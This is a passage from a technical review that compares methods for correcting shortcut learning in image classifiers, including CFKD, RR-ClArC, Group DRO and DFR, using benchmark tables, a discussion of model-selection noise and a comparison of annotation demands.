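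The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each version and applied every method to the same trained model. Four of the methods need group labels. The researchers ran these with the true labels and, where possible, with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heat maps so that a person can identify the groups. The table gives average group accuracy in percent on the test images. Figures in brackets are for SpRAy labels, and the last row averages the results with true labels.

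| Dataset (minority groups) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (2) | 51.1 | 52.1 (52.1) | 61.3 (64.2) | 78.6 (76.1) | 79.6 (86.8) | 94.5 |
| Squares (1) | 68.1 | 73.9 (68.8) | 77.1 (76.8) | 85.2 (76.2) | 92.4 (90.4) | 91.5 |
| Smiling (2) | 51.3 | 57.5 (54.0) | 56.3 (59.6) | 65.9 (64.6) | 68.7 (57.0) | 79.6 |
| Smiling (1) | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
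| Blond (2) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond (1) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17 (2) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17 (1) | 75.4 | 81.8 (77.5) | 81.0 (77.0) | 81.5 (76.5) | 75.1 (75.8) | 75.4 |
| Follicles (2) | 72.5 | 82.7 (76.1) | 79.2 (73.5) | 76.6 (78.3) | 79.8 (68.8) | 83.9 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

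The next table gives worst-group accuracy with true labels.

| Dataset (minority groups) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (2) | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Squares (1) | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling (2) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Smiling (1) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
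| Blond (2) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Blond (1) | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17 (2) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17 (1) | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Follicles (2) | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 60.5 | 63.4 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and that CFKD was the most consistent. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the second highest on two. It led RR-ClArC by five points on average group accuracy and by three on worst-group accuracy. P-ClArC did no better than Group DRO on worst-group accuracy.

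The bracketed figures show roughly how noisy the results are. On Squares, SpRAy's group labels were almost perfect, yet switching to them raised RR-ClArC's accuracy by 7 points on one version and lowered P-ClArC's by 9 on the other. Only two of CFKD's six wins are by more than 9 points, although luck is less likely to explain its strong results across so many datasets.

CFKD also had an advantage because its teacher was a model trained on a balanced version of each dataset, which a developer with a real shortcut would not have. DFR was at a disadvantage. Its designers recommend retraining the last layer on held-out images, but Delzer and Bender used a balanced subset of the original training data to keep the comparison even. In most cases, this subset was 32 images that the model already classified perfectly, so there was almost no error to learn from. Bender is also the first author of the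 original CFKD paper, so a test by an unconnected group would be valuable.

CFKD did not improve average group accuracy on Camelyon17 with one minority group, and it lowered worst-group accuracy by six points. The researchers could not find out why, because judging an edited tissue image requires expert knowledge.

### Choosing a model with two minority examples

With two validation images in a minority group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A poorly corrected model that classifies 30% of minority images correctly would have a 9% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 50 such models and their errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one scores 100%. A good model with 80% accuracy on minority images would get both right only 64% of the time.

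This problem affected P-ClArC and RR-ClArC most, because both required a search over many settings. On CelebA Blond with one minority group, P-ClArC worked best at layer 6 on the test images but at layer 1 on the validation images. On Follicles, computing the concept vector differently would have raised P-ClArC's accuracy from 76.6% to 81.1%. RR-ClArC was very sensitive to its settings, including a $\lambda$ that the researchers varied from 0.1 to 10 million. Group DRO and DFR had few settings to tune, so the search was less likely to select a bad model by chance.

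Wrong group labels made model selection worse. On CelebA Smiling, only 20% of the images that SpRAy placed in one minority group belonged there, and RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. One of the 20 RR-ClArC models with the highest validation scores would have nearly matched the best result with true labels, but it wasn't selected because validation images were mislabelled.

CFKD avoids group labels by using "feedback accuracy", the share of edited validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. With four edits per image, this measure is based on up to 800 judgements instead of two images per minority group. RRR chooses $\lambda$ by matching the two loss terms, which also requires no minority examples, but Delzer and Bender did not test this rule.

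### What this means for RRR and RBR

Delzer and Bender mention RRR and RBR only as background and did not run them, so their results do not show how either method would rank. RR-ClArC's second place is indirect evidence that gradient penalties can work with few minority examples, but RR-ClArC penalises a different gradient and uses different annotations. The 2024 comparison does not show how they would rank either, because it used other data with far more training images. Neither study provides evidence about RBR.

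Pixel masks would have suited only some of these datasets. An annotator could easily mark the background in Squares or the watermark in CelebA Smiling, but follicle size, gender and the colour of a tissue image all overlap with the evidence for the class.

The ranking could also change with more minority examples. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) compiles published results for blond-hair classification on a much larger CelebA training set, where Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 88.9%. With eight training images per minority group, it gained only one or two points on the same task. Group DRO's weak results in 2026 are therefore probably due more to the lack of data than to the method.

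Their own method, invariance pair guidance (IPG), trains the network to represent two images alike if they differ only in the shortcut. On Waterbirds-100, IPG reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% with 124 pairs, while the best result with the bounding boxes of Rao and colleagues was 56.1%. However, the pairs show birds pasted onto the opposite background, so they supply the combinations that the training data lack. They also cover 2.6% of the training set, compared with 1% for the boxes.

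### What each method asks of the annotator

| Method | What the annotator provides | Must someone know the shortcut first? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR, RBR | A mask of the wrong region | Yes | The shortcut needs its own pixels |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training and validation image | Yes | Needs enough minority images |
| DFR | Group labels for a balanced subset | Yes | The smallest group limits the subset |
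| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | "Present" or "absent" for a sample of images | Yes | The direction must separate the shortcut from relevant features |
| IPG | Pairs of images that differ only in the shortcut | Yes | Edits may change relevant features too |
| CFKD | A judgement on whether each edited image has changed class | No | Needs a good image generator and many judgements |

In the interactive loop, heat maps can help a person find the shortcut before marking it. But Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heat maps can miss a model's sensitivity to size, position or colour, and cannot highlight a feature that is absent. Clustering the heat maps with SpRAy does not reliably solve this. Delzer and Bender obtained usable group labels for only five of their nine datasets, and usually had to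 outline the clusters by hand.

The number of judgements also matters. RRR used a few dozen masks to correct a model on Decoy MNIST, while the 2026 study generated four edited images for each of 1,000 originals, which required 4,000 judgements per dataset. A pathologist would make these judgements more slowly than an oracle does. The 2023 CFKD paper proposes clustering similar edits so that an expert can reject a whole cluster at once, but this saves work only if the clusters separate edits to the shortcut from edits to the relevant feature.
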